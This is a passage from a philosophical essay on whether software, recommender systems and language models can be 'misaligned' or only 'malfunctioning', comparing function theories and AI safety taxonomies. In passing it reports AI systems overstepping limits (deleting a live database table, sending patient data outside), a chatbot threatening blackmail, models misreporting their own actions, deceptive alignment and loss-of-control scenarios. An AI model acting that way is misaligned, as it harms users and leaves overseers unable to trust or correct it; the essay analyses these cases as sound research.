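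Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 to leave history out. On his *causal role* theory, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system that we want to explain. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's ability to circulate oxygen. If we want to explain how doctors can diagnose patients with a stethoscope, the thumping has a function too. The theory can give the swamp duplicate's heart a function, but it has trouble with a heart that can't pump. Such a heart contributes nothing to circulation, and the theory gives no clear reason to say that it should. Millikan pressed this objection. Paul Davies has replied that historical theories explain malfunction no better.

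In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory specifically for artifacts. They start from a *use plan*, a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal using an object. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Designers work out such plans and pass them to users through manuals, labels and the shape of the object. The kettle's function is what it must contribute for the plan to succeed, which is boiling the water, as long as people have good reason to believe that it can.

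### What a trained network is for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the selected effects theory to language models. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, and the paper suggests that the function of a network's parameters is their role in reducing it. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. The paper holds that both processes nevertheless set a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

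By this standard, a base language model's function is to predict text, so it works properly when it continues a conspiracy theory in the same vein. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that later training can give a model a function that concerns the world, not only text. If so, the same false statement could be a success for a base model and a failure for the chat assistant built from it.

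But a function that comes from training depends on what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. Suppose the people who rated an assistant's answers tended to prefer flattery. Training then selected for flattery, much as natural selection favored hearts that pumped blood. On the selected effects theory, the assistant may be functioning properly when it praises a hopeless business plan.

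On the use plan theory, an assistant that flatters its users is malfunctioning, because the developers offer it as a way of getting sound advice, users follow that plan, and the flattery makes the plan fail. This holds even though the developers never designed the answers themselves. Similarly, a drug can be for lowering blood pressure even if the chemist who found it by testing thousands of compounds has no idea how it works. The theory is harder to apply where users improvise. If someone uses the assistant to rehearse a difficult conversation with a flatterer, the flattery contributes to that use.

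Under the causal role theory, whether something is malfunctioning depends on which ability someone chooses to explain. For example, flattery may contribute to the company's ability to keep its customers while interfering with the customers' ability to judge their own plans.

If the search engine that ranks pages by clicks learned its rankings from clicks, it works properly according to the selected effects theory but malfunctions according to the use plan theory. People who disagree about whether it is misaligned could therefore restate their whole disagreement as one about whether it malfunctions. This would avoid the question of agency, but they would still have to decide whether to judge a system by what its developers rewarded or by what they wanted.

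### Whether software can malfunction at all

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) raise a different difficulty for the proposal in *On malfunctioning software*, where they argue that a copy of a program can't malfunction in the way a machine can.

They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artifact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine, but it fails more often than other motors of the same model. An artifact *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Some film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user. The fumes from an ordinary car don't count as a misfunction, at least while no comparable car runs without them.

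Dysfunction involves a comparison with other items of the same type. If one ballpoint pen writes worse than others of its model, it dysfunctions. If every pen of that model writes badly, the model is badly designed, but none of the pens dysfunctions, because each writes as well as anyone could expect from that model.

Copies of a program are like pens of a badly designed model. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. Every copy then adds correctly. Floridi and colleagues judge each copy by the code it runs, so they conclude that no copy malfunctions and that the programmer made a mistake. They take the same view of a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online*. The update included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers wouldn't start. There was no normal copy of the update to compare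 the others with. If a copy fails because of a scratched disk or an overheated processor, they blame the hardware.

They allow that a whole program design can misfunction in a loose sense, when compared with another design for the same job. If one word processor restarts whenever a user performs a certain sequence of steps, and a rival doesn't, the first design misfunctions. Even then, they say, the fault always results from an error in the design or specification.

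If they are right, "working" and "malfunctioning" are the wrong terms for judging most of the software in dispute. The search engine runs the same code on every server, so no copy of it malfunctions, and the criticism has to be that it is badly designed. A neural network can't even be compared with what its programmer meant to write, because it computes exactly what its internal numbers determine and nobody meant to write different numbers.

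de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument. (This is the same Houkes who helped develop the theory of use plans.) They find two assumptions in it: that software is a self-contained unit, and that engineers use it to control a machine's behavior completely. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and creating and running it involves the activities of many people. Its performance can therefore vary without any hardware failure or design error. In a post about the paper, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

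This reply is especially strong for neural networks, because their developers don't control every answer. It shows that we can't always blame the designer. But whoever is to blame, a copy of a network that behaves exactly like all the others isn't broken in the way a starter motor with missing teeth is.

Maarten Franssen's broader definition would count such a copy as malfunctioning. He holds that calling something a malfunctioning K means that some feature of it gives people who want the result of using a K a reason not to use it. By this standard, both the program that adds instead of multiplying and the search engine malfunction. Floridi and colleagues object that an ordinary car's fumes are also a reason not to drive it, although the car works. A word this broad can describe almost anything that goes wrong, which is the defect Großmann fears in "misalignment". Keeping "malfunction" narrow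 means accepting, as Fresco and Primiero argued in *Miscomputation* (2013), that malfunction in the usual sense is only one way a computation can go wrong.

### Two ways to divide AI failures

AI safety researchers use both "malfunction" and "misalignment", but they disagree about how the two are related. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) treats misalignment as a kind of malfunction. A system is misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behavior, deviate from what people intended. In a "pure malfunction", it stops working as intended for some other reason. In their example, a user asked an early GPT model about a string of letters that was extremely rare in its training data, and it responded by explaining the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues think either kind of failure could cause people to lose control of a powerful AI system. Even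 if researchers solved alignment, pure malfunctions would remain a danger, because it is extraordinarily difficult to show in advance that a system has no unknown faults.

This scheme keeps the agency condition, or something close to it, since a system without goals can malfunction but can't be misaligned. A misaligned agent also malfunctions, so the scheme doesn't reserve "malfunction" for systems without goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "misaligned" much more widely. It counts a chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail as misaligned because the chatbot "produced outputs no one intended". By that standard, the answer about "distribute" would also count as misaligned, since nobody intended it.

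People also disagree about which failures involve goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, classifies AI systems that pursue their own goals under failures and limitations. One participant mentioned a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, presumably as a step in a larger job. The participant considered that step a goal of the AI. Another attributed harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Under the scheme in the *Playbook*, whether the deletion was misalignment could depend on which participant is right.

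Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, define misalignment so that it excludes malfunction. They begin with any action by an AI agent that falls outside what human ethics allows, and classify it by its circumstances. It is misuse if the situation contains something malicious, such as a harmful request, or if someone has deliberately corrupted the agent. Otherwise it is a malfunction if the agent is unreliable and misalignment if the agent is reliable. Their condition for misalignment is

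$$f(s) \notin \mathcal{A}_+, \quad s \in \mathcal{S}_+, \quad f = f_+^{\uparrow}$$

where *f* is the agent, *s* the situation, $\mathcal{A}_+$ the set of acceptable actions and $\mathcal{S}_+$ the set of benign situations. The upward arrow marks an agent that is uncorrupted and reliable. With a downward arrow, for an unreliable agent, the same formula defines malfunction.

In their example of malfunction, a person trapped by a fire asks an AI system to open an emergency door. The system's rules allow this when it is necessary to protect human life, but it misapplies them and refuses. In their example of misalignment, an AI system that summarizes records for an overcrowded hospital sends patients' data to an outside server to save time. Chen and colleagues tested 21 language models as agents in benign situations like the hospital one and found that misalignment was common.

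Chen and colleagues classify as a malfunction the case where an agent "remains competent but optimizes an unintended objective". This is goal misgeneralization, which Stix and colleagues list as a possible cause of misalignment. Whether such an agent is "reliable" depends on whether the word means pursuing an objective competently or pursuing the intended one. The two papers can therefore label the same failure differently, one as malfunction and the other as misalignment, while agreeing about what the agent did.

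### The joke at the funeral

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that misalignment occurs when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". They contrast it with mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realizing it. Their account seems at first to require more than agency, because one might think that only something with a mind can do anything knowingly.

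But they define "knowing" very broadly. A system's behavior is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process, or both. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small program that detects the factor in the system's internal activity, even if the system can't report the factor itself.

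Their example of a mistake is an AI system that jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't told the system. The joke would normally be funny. The harm depends on the user's surroundings, so the reason is extrinsic.

If the user had mentioned the funeral an hour earlier in the same conversation, the system would have the information, and a probe might well find it. If the system still told the joke, the reason could count as intrinsic and the joke as misaligned, even if the system had merely failed to connect the two remarks. We would call a person who did that thoughtless or forgetful.

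Shah and colleagues' first example of misalignment, which has even less to do with a mind, is a loan-decision program that rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups. The intrinsic reason they suggest is that part of the model changes its evaluation according to an applicant's protected status, and they don't claim that the program wants to exclude anyone.

Their definition drops the agency condition by replacing the question of whether the system knew, which is about a mind, with the question of where the cause of the harm is located. The second question makes sense for any trained system, whether or not it is an agent. The search engine puts a lurid page first because its developers trained it on clicks. The reason for the ranking is in the engine's training, and the developers wouldn't endorse that reason, so the engine is misaligned if the ranking does harm.

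Shah and colleagues define the word this way because they group risks by what people can do about them. If the cause of a harmful output is in the model, developers can in principle find it by examining the model, at least for a particular input. To find out why the joke was a mistake, they would have to learn about the funeral. An overseer who knew everything the system "knows", and always judged its outputs correctly, could rule out misalignment but not mistakes. Shah and colleagues compare the hidden factors to a person's unconscious biases, which affect decisions even though the person may be unable to describe them.

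The definition puts a biased loan-scoring program in the same category as a system that plots against its developers. Yet their diagram of the risk areas describes a misaligned AI as "an adversary", which doesn't fit the loan program. They address the difference by defining a narrower category, *deceptive alignment*, for a system that pursues a long-term goal, knows that people don't share it, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. So they require agency only for the kind of misalignment that worries them most.

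### Three thermostats

A single outcome can show what each vocabulary leaves out. Suppose a care home wants its bedrooms at 20 degrees, but they stay at 17, which is too cold for the residents. There are three possible explanations.

- The thermostat's sensor is broken. The dial is at 20, but the sensor reads three degrees too high.
- The thermostat works, but someone turned the dial to 17 by mistake.
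- A neural network runs the heating. Its developers rewarded it for keeping bedrooms at 20. In the building where they trained it, the hallway was always at 17 when the bedrooms were at 20, and the network learned to keep the hallway at 17. In the care home, the hallway and the bedrooms are equally warm.

The network is very good at what it learned. It turns up the boiler before a cold night and compensates when someone leaves the front door open.

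Someone who measured only the temperature couldn't tell these cases apart. If the staff brought in electric heaters, all three systems would cut back the boiler until the building returned to 17 degrees. MEG, the measure of goal-directedness, would give all three a high score for holding that temperature. To distinguish a fault from a wrong target, someone has to check the sensor and the dial, or test the network in a building where the hallway and the bedrooms differ.

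*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates a failure to set a goal from a failure to sense, decide or intervene in pursuit of it. The broken sensor is a failure to sense, and the wrong setting is a failure to set the goal. The network senses, decides and intervenes well, so its problem must be the goal. But the developers rewarded the right result, and training produced a target that nobody had set, the hallway at 17.

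The three taxonomies classify the cases as follows. None of them mentions thermostats, and Chen and colleagues wrote only about agents built on language models, so the entries are based only on the taxonomies' wording.

| Taxonomy | Broken sensor | Dial at 17 by mistake | Network that holds 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Pure malfunction | Neither, since the thermostat works as intended | Misalignment |
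| Chen and colleagues | Malfunction | Misalignment, on the formal definition | Malfunction |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment |

The entry for Chen and colleagues in the middle column is surely not what they want. The situation is benign and the thermostat is reliable, so the thermostat counts as misaligned under their formula for obeying its dial. They also say that misalignment stems from an agent's "internal thinking process", which would exclude the thermostat, but their formula doesn't include that requirement.

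The theories of function don't clearly classify the network as malfunctioning either. On the use plan theory, it is for keeping bedrooms warm and fails to do so. But every copy would fail in the same way, so Floridi and colleagues would call it badly designed. On the selected effects theory, one could argue that the network's function is to keep bedrooms warm, since holding the hallway at 17 earned a reward only because it kept the bedrooms at 20. Even then, the theory defines functions by the normal conditions in which selection took place. Healthy lungs don't supply oxygen under water, but we don't call them defective, because water isn't one of their normal conditions. The care home may likewise fall outside the network's normal conditions.

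Franssen's definition counts the network as malfunctioning, since the manager has good reason not to use it. But it also counts the thermostat with the broken sensor, so it doesn't distinguish two problems that need different fixes. A new sensor restores the thermostat, while the network has no part to replace, and better sensors or more computing power would only help it hold the wrong temperature more steadily. "Misaligned" is a convenient word for this combination of competence and a wrong target, which "malfunctioning" doesn't convey.

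A defender of the agency condition can accept this and say that the network is misaligned because it has a goal and is therefore an agent. But the thermostat with its dial set to 17 holds the same temperature in much the same way, and under the proposal it can only work or malfunction. If the difference is that the network plans for cold nights, the defender has to explain why a simpler network that learned the same wrong target without planning would only be malfunctioning. An engineer told only that this simpler network was malfunctioning would probably start by testing the sensor, and would find nothing wrong with it.

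## Recommender systems and other optimization without an agent

Recommender systems are the best-known real example of software that is good at reaching the wrong target. Researchers have called them misaligned for years, although few people think of a video feed as an agent. If this usage is correct, the agency condition is false. Defenders of the condition therefore have to explain what these researchers have noticed and how the researchers should describe it instead.

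### How a recommender works

A large platform has too many posts to assess each one closely for every user, so its recommender usually works in two stages. A fast program picks candidates, and a slower one, the *ranker*, predicts how the user will respond to each. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes Twitter's ranking as of April 2023, which relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

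The system then combines the predictions into a score. In simplified form,

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the predicted probability that the user responds to post *x* in way *k*, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that response. The system shows the posts with the highest scores, records what the user does, and uses these records to retrain the ranker.

Suppose post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while post B has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 6 percent chance of a reply. If only likes count, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.10 to B's 0.05. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.65 to A's 0.20. The ranker makes the same predictions in both cases, and they may be perfectly accurate.

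People therefore set objectives for a recommender in more than one place. They train the ranker to predict accurately, choose the weights, and test new versions on some users, keeping those that improve a measure such as time on the platform. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that most AI technologies optimize some set of metrics, and that these metrics define their objectives. Companies also change their metrics. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched its main targets from clicks to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012, while trying to make advertising pay at scale.

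### Clickbait as misalignment

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov et al., 2021) was early in applying the vocabulary of alignment to recommender systems. It describes the "recommender alignment problem" as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, which doesn't require the recommender to have goals of its own. It calls clickbait one of the earliest recognized examples of "recommender misalignment". Early systems often showed people whatever they were most likely to click on, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content.

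Companies usually deal with such problems one at a time. Designers notice and name a bad outcome, use examples labeled by people to train a program to detect it, and adjust the system to show less of it. Several companies also started using "dwell time", which is how long someone stays on a page before returning to the feed. But Stray and colleagues warn that replacing clicks with time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction.

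Someone who thinks only agents can be misaligned could replace "misaligned" with "badly designed" throughout a paper that applies alignment methods to recommender systems, and most of the paper's advice would stay the same. But the paper would lose its connection to the research those methods come from. One such method, inverse reward design, treats the objective a designer wrote down as imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted. If the same method helps with both a robot and a news feed, that is some reason to use the same word for what is wrong with them.

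### What the experiments found

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets the system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in random order. The tweets the system chose expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24). They also left users feeling slightly worse about their own political opponents.

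When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the system's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Calling the ranking misaligned with users' stated wishes is therefore fair for political tweets but an exaggeration for the whole feed.

Milli and colleagues also sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about as common. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from, rather than twenty, might do better. Still, the result suggests that a feed can match its users' wishes more closely without becoming much better for society.

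Ratings don't show whether a feed changes people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this question that *Science* published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) used a browser extension for ten days. After three days without changes, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, on a 100-degree scale, than people with unaltered feeds. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Almost three quarters noticed no effect on their experience.

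This is good evidence that the order of posts matters, but it doesn't show that ranking by engagement favors hostile posts. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones. They still think platforms probably amplify hostile political posts, because political posts in general get more engagement than other posts.

A later experiment complicates the idea that platforms maximize the time people spend on them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to the usual rankings or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives reduced hostility between parties slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations on average. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If X's own system had been maximizing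 time, no alternative should have increased it. The system was optimizing either for something else or for time but imperfectly, at least on the desktop computers in the study.

### Four candidates for what is misaligned

If something is misaligned when a feed ranks posts by engagement, it could be the trained ranker, its objective, the company that chose the objective, or the whole loop of users, ranker and company.

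The ranker is the natural candidate because it determines which posts people see. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, people's feelings changed even though the users, the company and the available posts stayed the same. But the example with likes and replies shows that a ranker can predict perfectly while the feed is bad. A company could use the same predictions to show people fewer posts that start quarrels.

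The trouble seems to require both a poor objective and something good at optimizing for it. One reason to blame the objective is that a company can change the weights and get a different feed without retraining the ranker. People also already say that a measure such as BLEU isn't aligned with what they want. But the same weights would be harmless with a ranker that predicted at random, and they do more damage as the predictions improve.

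Two examples in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) most clearly illustrate the case for attributing misalignment to the company. The paper distinguishes *direct alignment*, with the goals of a system's operator, from *social alignment*, with the goals of society. In the first example, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement, learns that it greatly increases political polarization, and carries on. The recommender does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment only. In the second, Mark is dismayed by the polarization, which illustrates how hard it is to choose the right goal. The software could be identical in both examples, so the difference must lie in Mark.

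This answer suits defenders of the agency condition. Companies are agents on most accounts, and "the recommender is misaligned" could be a loose way of saying that the company pursues ends its users don't share. (Who is to blame is a separate question, since people can be responsible for a misaligned system without being misaligned themselves.)

But a recommender can also produce results its own company doesn't want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, it promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than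 they wanted. The campaign exposed this demand, and the system learned from their responses to show them more. If the platform sincerely wanted people to sleep, the problem wasn't its aim.

Their explanation supports blaming the whole loop, because the effect depended on how users responded and how the system learned from them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, provide evidence of another kind. For about seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative opinions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they went on following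 them after it was off. Some of its influence was now in the users' own lists of accounts, where a better ranker wouldn't remove it. (Neither switch had a significant effect on hostility between parties, which also limits what we can conclude about X from the experiment that reordered posts.)

The loop can be called misaligned with users even though they are part of it, because groups often produce results that none of their members want. For example, if everyone at a concert stands up to see better, nobody sees better. A more serious difficulty is that the loop has no clear boundary, since advertisers and people who write posts also respond to the ranker.

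We don't have to choose the same answer for every feed. Someone repairing a feed should look for the change that would help most, which could be new weights for one feed and a chance to review old subscriptions for another. But only the answer that blames the company leaves the agency condition unchanged, and that answer doesn't fit the sleep campaign.

### Training a recommender for the long term

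The rankers described so far mostly favor posts that will get an immediate response. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over weeks or months. A system trained this way can get more reward by changing what users like.

Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of cooking videos and 20 percent of political ones. Each political video they see raises the chance that they will click on the next one by 5 percentage points, but their click rate for cooking videos stays the same. A recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next click always shows cooking and averages 3 clicks from ten videos. If a recommender shows only politics, the chance of a click rises from 20 to 65 percent over the ten videos, so it averages 4.25 clicks. Training a recommender to maximize total clicks therefore favors politics, and the user ends up with a strong interest in politics that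 they didn't have before.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a shift of this sort in simulated users. They compared how preferences developed under different recommenders with how they would have developed if users had seen random items. A short-sighted recommender and one trained by reinforcement learning both pushed users' preferences toward the same point, but the one trained by reinforcement learning pushed more strongly and scored 35 percent worse on their measure of unwanted change. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have.

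Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, explain how such a policy can arise even when the system has no record of users' opinions. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the pictures. The system has identical data about them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect clicks without appearing in the data. If recommendations also affect opinions, a system can learn that some recommendations lead to more clicks later, without representing the change of opinion that causes the increase. In their simulation, which was far smaller than a real platform, a standard learning method called Q-learning consistently learned to polarize users early and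 then show them content that matched their new views.

Recommenders like these are closer to being agents. A simple device that shows whatever this user is most likely to click on would show cooking videos, while an agent that wants as many total clicks as possible would show politics. By Orseau and colleagues' comparison, a recommender that shows politics is therefore better described as the agent than as the device. Together with its training process, it also passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would learn a different policy if political videos stopped changing people's interests. It still might not meet Carlsmith's standard, because Q-learning can estimate the long-term reward of each action in each situation by trial and error, without a model of what will happen to the user.

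This makes the agency condition awkward to apply. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, both recommenders pushed users in the same direction, one further than the other. If only the long-term recommender is enough of an agent, then only it can be misaligned. Defenders of the condition can reply that if someone blocked the long-term recommender's way of changing users, it would find another with more training. That is a reason for concern, but a short-sighted recommender that keeps retraining also finds new kinds of clickbait after someone removes the old ones. Both systems continue toward a target despite obstacles, so perhaps that is all a system needs to be aligned or misaligned.

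### Whether optimization is enough

Under this weaker condition, any optimization process can be aligned or misaligned. Such a process reliably pushes some part of the world toward a narrow set of outcomes, but it doesn't have to represent or want those outcomes.

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines have purposes. They called behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition, and they were especially interested in *feedback*, in which a machine uses its distance from its goal to correct what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its regular motion leads to no final condition. A ranker with a fixed formula gets no feedback on how far it is from its target, but the loop that retrains the ranker on clicks does.

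Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose put into a machine applies to any machine that optimizes, whether or not it is an agent in a richer sense. One of his examples was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country really wants, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about.

Alex Flint gave a more exact definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An optimizing system tends to move into a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it along the way. A thermostat, a boiler and a room together form such a system. When someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature drops and then recovers. Flint defines the whole system, including its surroundings, as what optimizes, which is consistent with treating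 the recommender, its users and its company as one loop.

The loop fits the definition only roughly. Its target set consists of states in which people engage a lot, and when a popular topic goes stale, retraining finds another. But according to Luo and colleagues' explanation of the sleep campaign, the recommender had been stuck because it showed some users too little celebrity content to learn that they wanted more. A better optimizer would not have needed the campaign to correct this.

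A larger problem is that a ball in a bowl also meets the definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl and returns there after a nudge. If optimization were enough to make something aligned or misaligned, every such ball would be one or the other, which would be strange. We can avoid this by also requiring that someone set a target for the process.

Flint describes another property that separates the recommender from the ball: some optimizing systems are *retargetable*, meaning that a small change to one part sends the whole system toward a different target. Changing the weights can do this to a feed, and turning the dial can do it to a thermostat. To move the ball's resting place, someone would have to reshape or tilt the bowl. Aligning a thing means adjusting where it is heading, so the word is most useful when a small change can redirect it. The table applies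 both additions to further cases.

| Process | Where it tends to go | Has anyone set a target for it? | Can a small change redirect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | The bottom | Usually not | No |
| Thermostat, boiler and room | The set temperature | Yes | Yes, with the dial |
| Recommender that retrains | High engagement | Yes | Yes, with the weights |
| Natural selection | Organisms that leave more descendants | No | Rarely |
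| Selective breeding | Animals with the traits breeders select | Yes | Yes, by selecting other traits |
| Market | Prices that balance supply and demand | Sometimes | Sometimes, with a tax |

With these additions, natural selection is neither aligned nor misaligned. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are bad for us, but nobody meant evolution to do anything else. Selective breeding is different because breeders have aims. If they want healthy chickens but select for rapid growth, they may get birds too heavy to walk properly, and "misaligned" describes such a program quite well. The terms also fit some markets but not others. Governments create markets in pollution permits and can check whether they reduce pollution, but nobody designed the market for second-hand furniture.

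So optimization toward a target can explain misdirected competence in place of agency, and we can apply this explanation to recommenders without treating them as agents. It doesn't cover every current use of "misaligned". The payment to Daniel was a single mistake, and a loan-scoring program with fixed rules doesn't steer anything back on course after a disturbance. People who call these misaligned are relying only on the behavior's failure to meet a standard.

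### Economies and states

Some writers apply alignment language to whole societies. In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which continue in much the same direction no matter which agents carry them out. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and begin to trade mostly with one another. Any company that slows down to consult people loses business to the others, so replacing a reckless manager with a careful one achieves little. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

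*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions will need people less and have less incentive to serve them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*'s summary of the argument, the economy, culture and states could each lose their alignment with human preferences independently. Kulveit and colleagues add that misalignment in one could spread to the others, for instance if companies spent their profits from AI on lobbying. All this could happen without any AI system disobeying its operator, which in Korinek and Balwit's terms would be a failure of social alignment but not of direct alignment.

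One objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about this and help them prevent it. They might, but people who see a harmful trend coming can't always stop it, especially if acting alone would hurt them. For example, a company that kept its human workers for the good of society could still go bankrupt.

It is less clear whether "misaligned" is the best word here. Critch's process resembles the recommender loop because it returns to its course after someone replaces a manager. The argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't require this kind of self-correction. Institutions could stop serving people when their incentives to do so weaken, even if they weren't heading toward any target. A defender of the agency condition could therefore say that the economy no longer serves people, instead of calling it misaligned, and leave out very little. Saying only that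 a recommender no longer serves people would leave out more, because the recommender, like the network that heated the care home, is competent but directed at a wrong target.

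## Whether language models and AI agents meet the agency condition

Premise 3 of the category-error argument is that a particular system is not an agent. Whether this is true of a language model may depend on how developers trained it and how people run it, so a base model, a chat assistant and a model that works for hours with tools need separate answers. All three are agents in the thin sense used in reinforcement learning, since each has a policy. People disagree about whether these systems pursue goals.

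### Base models

Premise 3 is most plausible for a base model. The text it trains on stays the same whatever the model predicts, so training never rewards it for steering events toward an outcome.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a rule, such as a pendulum. They argue that systems that optimize a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems, so we shouldn't expect a model to become one without considerable effort. That argument is weak by itself, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Programs that write grammatical English are also extremely rare among possible programs, yet training produces them.

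In one of their experiments, they trained small networks to predict, symbol by symbol, the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. When the networks then continued from their own outputs, they moved toward the lowest point themselves, and larger networks got closer. A network trained only to predict an optimizer's steps can therefore act like an optimizer, which is something like pursuing a goal.

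A base model learns mostly from text about people, who have many different goals. If prompted with half a story about a thief, it writes the rest of the theft, and if prompted with half a police report, it writes the rest of the investigation. The thief's goal helps us predict the first text but not the second, so the goal seems to belong to the character and not to the model. This is less clear if someone connects the model to tools and begins its text with a description of a tireless assistant, because the character's plans would then affect the world.

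### How hard chat assistants try

Developers train chat assistants to do what users ask, so the obvious candidate for an assistant's goal is the one in the request. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully eight models used their abilities to achieve such goals. In simplified notation, their score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

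where *R* is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best average result the model could get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices give 15 centimeters, full use of its abilities would give 18, and it actually builds 17, its score is two thirds. A weak model can still score 1 by doing its best.

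Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to estimate $R_c$. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks, and it could measure the blocks any number of times with an inaccurate ruler. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities across the tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but went ahead with only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

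This is poor evidence for premise 3, since a lazy employee has goals too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have been pursuing a competing goal from their training, such as keeping answers short. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model. But a high score doesn't show that a system is an agent, because a thermostat that always uses its one ability would score 1. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions.

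### Maps and plans inside a model

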